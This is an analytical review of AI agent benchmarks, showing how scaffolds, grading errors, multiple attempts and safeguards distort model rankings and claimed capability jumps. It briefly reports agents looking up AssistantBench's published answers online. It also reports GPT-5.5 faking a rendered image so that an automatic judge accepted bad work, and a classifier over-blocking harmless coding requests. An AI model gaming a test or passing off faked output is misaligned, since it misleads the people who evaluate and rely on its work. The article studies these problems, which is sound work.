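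Most benchmarks had a scaffold built for them, and the researchers also ran a general-purpose scaffold on three. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-agent beat the general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, the specialized CORE-Agent won 9 of 12. Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, had two specialized scaffolds. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

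The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects HAL scores for two scaffolds, SWE-agent and the generalist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet's 22-point lead did not change. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, and only the almost 14 points it lost beyond the other two could change how the models rank.

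### Defects in the logs

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for errors and shortcuts, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. The most serious defect was in a tau-bench scaffold, taken from the benchmark's official code, that puts worked examples in the prompt. The examples included tasks from the test itself. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on attempts with this scaffold before they noticed, and they dropped all of its results.

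Other defects were harder to assign to the model, the scaffold or chance. In AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches, the instructions are to return an empty answer if the agent can't find the information. One scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful, so some models explained why they had abstained, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. In the scores, this looks like a poor fit between those models and that scaffold. Some scaffolds also failed silently when a model service refused requests that arrived too fast, and the grader counted each refusal as a failed task.

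On AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode (a set of scientific programming problems), agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Without these obstacles, the agents might still have failed for other reasons. Agents also gained points they hadn't earned. In eight AssistantBench attempts, they found the benchmark's published answers online.

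### Reliable rankings of systems, less reliable rankings of models

When Hardy and colleagues analyzed HAL, it held 29,923 usable attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. They fitted their log-odds equation to each benchmark and calculated how reliable different claims were.

| Claim | Lowest of the nine benchmarks | Highest |
|---|---|---|
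| This system is better than that one | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| This model is better than that one | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Two scaffolds agree on the models' relative scores | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The bottom row gives the expected correlation between the models' results in two scaffolds on the same tasks. If scores are normally distributed, two scaffolds with correlation r rank a random pair of models in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The correlation is lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.15, which gives a probability of 55%, barely better than chance. It is highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85, which gives 82%.

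These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58, which corresponds to 50% to 70% agreement on pairs. For CORE-Bench Hard, it runs from 0.63 to 0.95, which corresponds to 72% to 90%. The intervals don't overlap, so the benchmarks probably differ, but the size of the difference can't be established from these data.

The number of tasks doesn't explain the difference. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks and CORE-Bench Hard has 45. Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks alone could raise reliability above 0.75 only on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

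The high figures for complete systems seem to conflict with *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), which compares the ten leading systems on other leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, none of the 45 possible pairs shows a significant difference. The top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and now span 3.6.

Both findings can be right because reliability is lower among similar competitors, and HAL's systems range from cheap, weak models to the strongest of their time. A leaderboard can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones very well but give almost no information about which of the leaders is best.

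A ranking can be repeatable and still be wrong. The same paper regraded SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median system's repairs that the original tests had accepted. Eight of the 18 pairs of neighboring systems that had different scores changed order.

### Where the variance lies

Two or three scaffolds per benchmark are too few to estimate the variance between scaffolds well, so Hardy and colleagues also fitted one equation to all nine benchmarks together. The table gives their estimates as standard deviations in log-odds. Each share is the squared estimate divided by the total variance, which includes the fixed residual variance of 3.29.

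| Source | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 | 31% |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 | 30% |
| Residual | 1.81 | fixed | 17% |
| Scaffold's fit with a task | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 | 5% |
| Model's fit with a task | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 4% |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 | 3% |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 | 3% |
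| Scaffold's fit with a benchmark | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 | 2% |
| Model-scaffold pairing on one benchmark | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 | 2% |
| Model's fit with a benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 1% |
| Model-scaffold pairing on all benchmarks | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 | 1% |

The choice of model still matters, even though models account for only 3% of the variation in single attempts. Most of that variation comes from differences in task difficulty, which cancel out when every model attempts the same tasks. A model one standard deviation above average would turn a 50% chance of success into 69%. Papers that report a small share for "the agent" need the same careful reading, including a check of whether they mean the model, the scaffold or the two together.

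Models and scaffolds have almost the same estimated main effect, but the interval for scaffolds runs from near zero to about twice the estimate for models. Hardy and colleagues put the probability that models vary more than scaffolds at about 50%. The data are hardly enough to determine which varies more, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

Hardy and colleagues are more confident about individual tasks, giving an 84% probability that the choice of scaffold changes which tasks an agent solves more than the choice of model does. Liu and Han did not find this in their software repair experiment, where replacing the scaffold changed about as many outcomes as a rerun. The results most likely differ because Liu and Han compared three mature coding scaffolds, while the ones in HAL differ much more. For example, SeeAct works from screenshots of web pages, and the generalist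 acts by writing Python code. Hardy and colleagues also list the leaking tau-bench scaffold among those in their data, which may have inflated the scaffold effects on that benchmark.

### Pooling benchmarks

If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. By the estimates in the table, the error variance with one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks has three parts: 0.27 for the model's fit with the benchmark, 0.30 for its pairing with the scaffold on that benchmark, and 0.13 for its pairing with the scaffold across all benchmarks. Using nine benchmarks divides the first two parts by nine and leaves the third unchanged. This raises the calculated reliability from 0.46 to 0.76, close to the published figures.

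Most of the remaining error is the general pairing effect, which only more scaffolds can reduce. By the same calculation, a second scaffold would raise reliability to about 0.84. That number depends heavily on the estimate of 0.36 in the bottom row of the table, which could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.61.

Hardy and colleagues tested the pooled estimates against four outside benchmarks, leaving out any HAL benchmark that shared tasks with the one being predicted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.79 for the model effects from the equation, compared with 0.46 for each model's plain average score on HAL. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements was statistically significant by itself. Some of the gain is probably because only nine of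 the 54 models have results on every benchmark, so plain averages compare models tested on different benchmarks.

### Accuracy and price-performance

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used HAL to study how much accuracy a given amount of money buys. Their initial regression predicted a configuration's accuracy, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, and it explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

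The regression accounts for cost, so the result doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more for accuracy. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks with each of two scaffolds, at a cost of $20 with one and $200 with the other. An analysis of accuracy would find no scaffold effect, but the regression would give the cheaper scaffold a large positive effect. Gundlach and colleagues report cases in which a specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist for about a hundredth of the cost. That saving would matter a great deal to a buyer, but it isn't evidence about what the agent can do.

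*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of financial research tasks, also shows that whether scaffolds or models matter more depends on the outcome measured. It tested three models in each of three scaffolds. On one measure of the answers, scaffolds accounted for 29% of the variation within questions and models for 9%. On a quality score for the same tasks, the figures were 2% and 4%.

The regression also favors scaffolds because most of them ran on only one benchmark, so it can fit a scaffold's effect exactly to that benchmark. A model gets a single effect for all benchmarks, even if it is good at programming and poor at browsing. In Hardy and colleagues' terms, the regression credits scaffolds, but not models, with their fit to the benchmark. Entering cost first may further reduce the credit models get, because strong and weak models differ partly in their price per token.

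Gundlach and colleagues also compared model rankings between scaffolds, this time by accuracy. On SciCode, the order was largely the same. On GAIA, Kendall's tau was 0.17, so a pair of models kept its order 58% of the time. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated, although Hardy and colleagues found more agreement between scaffolds on this benchmark than on any other.

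The two analyses probably conflict because they compared different sets of models. The Claude Code results that Gundlach and colleagues describe are for Claude models, which are more alike than the 34 models in Hardy and colleagues' CORE-Bench data. Small differences can easily reverse the order of similar models, and each score comes from one run on 45 tasks. If 15% of outcomes flip between reruns, such a score has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gundlach and colleagues also kept the higher score when a model had run at two reasoning-effort settings in the same scaffold. Their comparison of one model in two scaffolds can therefore compare two effort settings as well, which adds to the apparent reordering.

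### Rank order on fewer tasks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that absolute scores shift when the scaffold changes, while rank order stays stable. The paper ranks different things from Hardy and colleagues, so its finding does not directly contradict theirs.

Ndzomga studied whether a benchmark could use fewer tasks. The data came from seven HAL benchmarks and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, with five attempts per task. An "agent" here is a model in a scaffold. To test how well a smaller benchmark would work for a new scaffold, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold, chose a subset of tasks based on the other agents' results, and checked how well the subset predicted the full-benchmark results of the agents set aside.

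| Agents predicted | Rank correlation | Share of score variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| In the same scaffold as the others | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| In a new scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The entries use the best task-selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so a new scaffold barely changed them.

The same systems keep a stable order whether they are ranked on some of the tasks or all of them, but this does not show that models keep their order across scaffolds. If model A beats model B in one scaffold and loses to it in another, a good subset will reproduce both results and correlate perfectly with the full benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's rank correlation for a new scaffold stayed above 0.90, while Hardy and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.15 between the models' results in the benchmark's two scaffolds. The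 high rank correlations are consistent with the reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 that Hardy and colleagues found for complete systems. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the subset's results.

Ndzomga argues that rankings are safer than scores because a distortion that stretches or shifts the whole scale doesn't change the models' order. This is true of a scaffold's main effect but not of an interaction between model and scaffold.

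### Leaderboards with developers' own entries

Developers submit their own systems to the main SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench leaderboards, whereas HAL's organizers decide what to run. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reconstructed the model and scaffold behind each SWE-bench Verified entry. Among models that appear in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds. Among scaffolds with at least two models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points.

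Gaps of this kind grow with the number of entries, so the 15.6-point and 12.0-point differences aren't directly comparable. Both also cover scaffolds of very different ages, which helps explain why they are much larger than the few points Liu and Han found between current scaffolds.

Five combinations of model and scaffold had been submitted more than once, on different dates. Their scores differed by 2.6 to 23.2 points between submissions, with a median of 5.4. Two ordinary reruns would differ by only about 1.7 points. In at least some cases, something must have changed under the same label, most likely the scaffold's version or settings.

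The paper also fitted a model in which scaffold and model effects add up, and it explained 98.9% of the variation in 20 scores. This is weaker evidence against an interaction between scaffold and model than it seems. With ten scaffolds and seven models, the fit has 16 free parameters and would explain about 79% of the variation in 20 scores of pure noise. It leaves only four degrees of freedom for detecting an interaction.

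*Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* analyzes 52,104 Terminal-Bench attempts and concludes that the benchmark has too few tasks to separate neighboring ranks. It also argues that the scaffold can matter far more than the choice of agent, because Claude Opus 4.5's scores span 15 points across four scaffolds, more than the gap between second and third place. But neighbors in a ranking have similar scores by definition, so almost any other difference will look large next to the gap between them. Bulut's results for Terminus 2 suggest that the order of models on this benchmark is fairly stable, even though their scores change.

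Letting developers choose the scaffold biases estimates of model and scaffold effects in ways that are hard to correct. A company with a strong model may also have good scaffold engineers, so an analyst can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Developers are also unlikely to submit a model and scaffold that worked badly together, so leaderboards contain too few of these pairings to measure how models and scaffolds interact.

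### Missing pairings and single attempts

Even on HAL, a third of the possible pairings are missing from the data that Hardy and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Pairings tested | Pairings possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 36 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 102 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 42 |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 26 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 51 |
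| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 38 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 48 |
| tau-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 69 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 26 |

USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, has 14 model-scaffold pairings for 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two did. For these benchmarks, the estimated agreement between scaffolds depends mostly on the assumption that the effects are normally distributed.

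Expensive combinations of model and scaffold are more likely to be missing from the data. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, often a general one and one built for that benchmark, so the results may not carry over to the scaffolds people use at work.

Cost also explains why most HAL configurations ran only once. Ndzomga puts the median price of a run on SWE-bench Verified Mini at $163 and the highest at $1,600. With single runs, it is easy to mistake noise for a finding. Kapoor and colleagues report as surprising that higher reasoning effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, chance alone would produce at least 18 such cases on average, because ties also count as failures to raise accuracy.

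Noise affects estimates of interactions most. At a flip rate of 15%, the score from one run on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and an interaction estimated from four such runs has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34 points lower with the generalist than with SWE-agent, a drop far beyond the noise. The drop for o4-mini was 14 points larger, a difference of less than two standard deviations, so it could reflect a poor fit with the generalist or an unlucky run.

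## Claimed capability jumps re-examined

In late November 2025, HAL's organizers reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of the tasks on CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark on reproducing published papers. By December 3, they had raised its score to 95% and declared the benchmark solved. The score rose because the scaffold and the grading changed, while the model stayed the same.

### CORE-Bench: a new scaffold and corrected grading

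The 42% came from CORE-Agent, the scaffold HAL used to compare models on this benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code and also found mistakes in the grading. HAL's team spent three days checking both results.

| Setup for Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 19 of 45 | 42% |
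| Claude Code, original grading | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The new scaffold therefore added 36 points and the corrected grading about 18. A single run on 45 tasks has a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, so chance explains very little of the 36. Greater spending doesn't explain it either, because the new scaffold cost less to run. HAL's page on *Claude Code* lists $87 for that run, and its page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 for CORE-Agent. *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* shows that the model also scored 42% in the old scaffold at high effort, so more reasoning made no difference there.

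HAL ran three other Claude models in both scaffolds under the original grading, and those results do not show that Claude Code is simply the better scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

Before Carlini's run, the best result was 51%, from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent. Replacing only the model with Opus 4.5 lowers that score by 9 points, as does replacing only the scaffold with Claude Code, but replacing both raises it by 27. Whichever change comes second adds 36 points, so the share of the improvement attributed to the model or the scaffold depends on the order of the changes. This interaction between model and scaffold is about five times as large as the noise in an estimate from four single runs.

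HAL's team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Neither explanation fits perfectly, because Sonnet 4, from the older generation, gained 13 points. But that gain is only about twice the noise in a difference between two runs.

The grading errors came from reasonable decisions. When the team built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval calculated from the results. If the code gives the same number every time, the interval has no width, and an answer that differs only in a late decimal place fails. Other tasks had more than one valid reading, and the grader accepted only one. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers as correct on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth task because the data it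 needs are no longer online.

These errors hardly affected scores when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, but they prevented the automatic grader from awarding much more than 80% to an agent that could solve nearly every task. Faulty grading can thus hide progress at the top of a benchmark.

The 18 points for grading apply only to Claude Code's answers. If the original grader had also wrongly rejected CORE-Agent's answers on all eight tasks, CORE-Agent's corrected score would be 27 of 44, or 61%. If it had wrongly rejected none, the score would be 19 of 44, or 43%. With correct grading, the gap between the scaffolds is therefore between 34 and 52 points.

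### SWE-bench Verified: scores that rose without new models

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, made a similar correction to a whole set of scores. According to the changelog on its SWE-bench Verified page, a major upgrade on February 12, 2026 changed the scaffold, the task environments and the token limits. Epoch reran the most important models and found that performance improved significantly.

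The models were the same before and after the upgrade, so none of that improvement came from better models. But the upgrade changed three things at once, and the changelog doesn't list their separate effects or the change for each model. A chart plotting older models under the old method and newer ones under the new would show a jump in early 2026 that partly reflected Epoch's engineering. Epoch avoids this by leaving the old results out of its default chart.

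The upgraded scaffold is still simple. The model takes one action at a time, sees the output, and gets a reminder of how many tokens remain. The model has a command line and two editing tools, chosen because leading model developers already use them in their own interfaces. The limits are high, and Epoch has seen models reach them only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. Models therefore didn't need an elaborate scaffold to score well, although an unsuitable one could hold them back.

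Epoch also examined the effect of leaving out tasks, a practice that makes many published scores hard to compare. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the worst case, dropping 16 tasks could change a score by 3.2 points. The real effect is probably far smaller, because agents had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in another test. Removing the same tasks from GPT-5 mini's result on the Bash Only leaderboard lowers it from 59.9% to 59.8%.

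Faulty tests are a larger problem. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of benchmark tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks. If those tests had rejected every correct repair, no agent could have scored above 84% without cheating.

Yet Claude Opus 5 scored 96.6% in the runs by Gupta and colleagues. One explanation is that a flawed test rejects only some correct repairs, and better models more often write ones that meet its unstated requirements. Another is that the official fixes were in the models' training data, which is the second problem OpenAI raised. The same flaw can therefore make scores too low for a model that writes a different correct repair and too high for one that reproduces the official fix from training.

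Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, paid four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review repairs that had passed the tests, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs. The agents had no chance to revise them, as human contributors normally would, so the rejected repairs were not necessarily worthless. Still, a score of 80% doesn't mean that a project would accept the agent's first attempt for 80% of bug reports.

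### Several attempts beside one

Launch announcements have sometimes listed scores based on several attempts per task in the same row as single-attempt scores. In 2025, Anthropic reported two SWE-bench Verified scores for several of its models. One came from a single attempt at each task. For the other, which it called "high compute," the system made several attempts at each task, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

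| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, one chosen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |

For the higher figures, the system had to submit one repair without seeing the hidden tests, so they are not pass@k. They are fair scores for a system that costs several times as much to run, and Anthropic explained the method in its notes. Problems arise when readers compare figures from different columns.

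OpenAI's o3, for example, had a published score of 69.1%. Sonnet 4 leads it by 3.6 points with a single attempt and by 11.1 points with several attempts and selection, so about two thirds of the larger lead comes from the extra attempts and the selection. Comparing a single-attempt score with a multiple-attempt score can also hide progress. Sonnet 4's single-attempt score is only 2.4 points above 3.7 Sonnet's multiple-attempt score, but the gain is 9.0 points when both models get one attempt and 9.9 when both get several.

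Comparisons within one developer's series have other problems. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine Claude launch scores on this benchmark and notes how Anthropic obtained them. The smallest step, from 80.9% for Opus 4.5 to 81.42% for Opus 4.6, amounts to fewer than three tasks. The Opus 4.6 score is an average of 25 trials, so it contains little rerun noise, but Anthropic had also changed the prompt, which could easily account for the whole difference.

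Independent tests in one shared scaffold avoid most of these problems. In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers ran the current generation of models for their Bash Only leaderboard. Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because they didn't come from the laboratories that built the models.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analyses. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1%.

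The benchmark's developers have since changed the 16.1% figure to 15.8%, which matches 38 of 240 projects. US export controls had interrupted the original test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 16.1% therefore represents 35 of 218, and it would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the remaining 22.

The evaluation setup had changed since October along with the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the benchmark's developers switched to stronger scaffolds, using Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. They also added a tool for operating graphical programs and gave each project up to 24 hours. A second agent now acts as a critic, which opens the finished files, checks them against the client's instructions and sends the work back for revision. The developers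 say this loop improved the results, but they don't report by how much.

| Agent | Setup | Budget per project | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | Original | | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with critic | $50 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with critic | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with critic | $150 | 15.8% |

The closest like-for-like comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same scaffold. The gap is 7.5 points, or 18 projects, with a standard error of about 3 points even without pairing results by project, so it is unlikely to be chance. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but part of that covered its higher price per token, and the developers set both budgets so that most projects would finish without reaching them.

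The newest model can reasonably be credited with 7.5 of the 13.3 points gained since October. The other 5.8 points come from some mix of better models, the new scaffold, the critic and the larger budgets. Running one of the older models in the new setup would have separated the effect of better models from that of the other changes, but the published results don't include such a run.

The choice of judge could have made the jump look much larger. The developers built an automatic judge from a leading AI agent and calibrated it on four older models, which human judges had given a combined score of 3.3%. They then used it to score two new models.

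| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5 would have scored about six times as high as the older models under the automatic judge, but less than twice as high under the human scores. In one architecture project, it faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of producing it from its 3D model, and detecting the fake required opening the model in the right software. This judge accepted bad work that looked good, whereas CORE-Bench's grader had missed good work by strong agents. Both had worked well on weaker agents, and their errors appeared only with stronger ones.

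Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, that is 99 successes against about 50. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points in an unpaired comparison, so chance in single attempts can't explain it. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that this result alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can do previously impossible tasks.

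That conclusion holds only if the rest of the setup was the same. If the November runs followed the July rules, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, so their scores are fairly comparable. GPT-6 Astra would have run in Codex, so its gap with Fable 5.2 would include the difference between the scaffolds. Budgets could also matter. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, so with budgets of $50 for Opus 5.5 and $150 for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.2 could use about one and a half times as many tokens. This alone seems unlikely to double the score, but nobody has published a run of Opus 5.5 with the larger budget.

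One independent test gives some support for a large lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's model, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of other benchmarks. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks and grading differ from those of the Remote Labor Index, so the two gaps may be similar in size by coincidence, but they are in the same direction.

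### The other rows of the November table

The comparison table in that announcement has 15 rows of scores, and one of Anthropic's two new models leads in 13. The two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Franzen (2026) reviewed the results and accompanying notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The test conditions vary from row to row.

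| Test | Result | Condition that affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes fit to merge) | Fable 5.2 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% | Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting, Carbon at medium |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | Mythos 5.2 ahead of GPT-6 Cyber | The laboratories used different tasks |
| AA-Briefcase (office work), head to head | Opus 5.5 1,800, Fable 5.2 1,785 | A judge compares finished work |
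| AA-Briefcase, written requirements | Fable 5.2 ahead of Opus 5.5 | Same work, different grading |
| Business automation | Carbon 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4% | |

Fable leads Carbon by 8 points on FrontierCode, but the two models ran at different effort settings. The comparison is valid for those settings, though it doesn't show which model is better when each runs at its best setting. The table alone doesn't show how much of the lead would remain if Carbon ran at a higher setting.

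More effort doesn't always raise the score, though. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per FrontierCode task and scored lower than at the next setting down, so the table shows the score from that lower setting. Reporting the best of several settings also gives a developer a small advantage from luck. At high effort, two settings below the maximum, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task and scored almost the same as Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting, which cost $12.82 per task. For a buyer, scores at similar cost are more useful than each model's top score.

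The 15-point gap in the head-to-head ranking is tiny. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 52% for 15 points. The head-to-head ranking is therefore a near-tie, which doesn't really contradict Fable 5.2's lead under the other way of grading AA-Briefcase.

Anthropic held the scaffold fixed in at least one test. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that Fable 5.2 beat other leading models run in the same harness on RoboDojo, where models control a simulated two-armed robot. But as on the Bash Only leaderboard, the shared scaffold may suit some models better than others.

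### One model name, more than one model

Safeguards can lower a model's score without any change in the model itself. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, as a result, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the new model. The fallback affected about 8% of tasks in one index. If Opus 4.8 is 20 points worse on such tasks, that would lower the overall score by only 1.6 points. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, however, the fallback rate was 100%, so we can learn very little about Fable 5 from a score there.

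Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 that month and re-released it in July with an additional cybersecurity classifier, a program that flags risky requests. The classifier also flagged many harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below its score in June. Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3%.

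The June score was about 65%, 19.5 points above Opus 4.8. If the classifier sent whole tasks of average difficulty to Opus 4.8, it would have to send roughly half of them for the fallback to explain a 10-point drop. That may be plausible for long coding tasks, since each one involves many requests and any of them could trigger the classifier. Switching models in the middle of a task could also lower the score more than using Opus 4.8 from the start. On Mercor's tests of professional services, where few requests look like hacking, scores barely changed.

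When a model's score understates its skill, the next model's improvement looks too large. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, compared the scores that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 in September. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the score nearly doubled, from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 received a zero wherever its safeguards intervened, so some of the 14-point gain reflects fewer interruptions rather than greater skill. The two effects can't be separated without knowing the number of interruptions. Claude Opus 5, which had Anthropic's best earlier result on the test, scored 26.9%, which suggests a smaller advance of 4.5 points.

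Paying users get the model with its safeguards, so the 17.1% was a fair description of the product. Researchers measuring how fast models are improving should treat the safeguards as part of the surrounding software.

### METR's time horizon: a check that changed little

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

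METR makes most of its measurements with two scaffolds of its own. One is a version of the simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate them. Critics argued that commercial scaffolds, which have had far more engineering, would give longer time horizons. If so, METR's published estimates would be too low, and a switch to better scaffolds would look like a jump in capability.

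In February 2026, METR tested this with two models. The percentages come from repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating both horizons.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial one came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The estimates changed little between scaffolds, and neither difference was statistically significant. The two scaffolds were nearly evenly matched for Opus 4.5, while the evidence for GPT-5 leaned toward METR's own scaffold.

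The test was also fairly generous to the commercial scaffolds. The researcher looked for tasks where these scaffolds did much worse than METR's own, read those transcripts for technical faults, and regraded correct answers that had failed because of a stray space or line break. Checking only the commercial scaffolds' failures could only raise their scores. Increasing the token budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million per attempt hardly changed the horizon.

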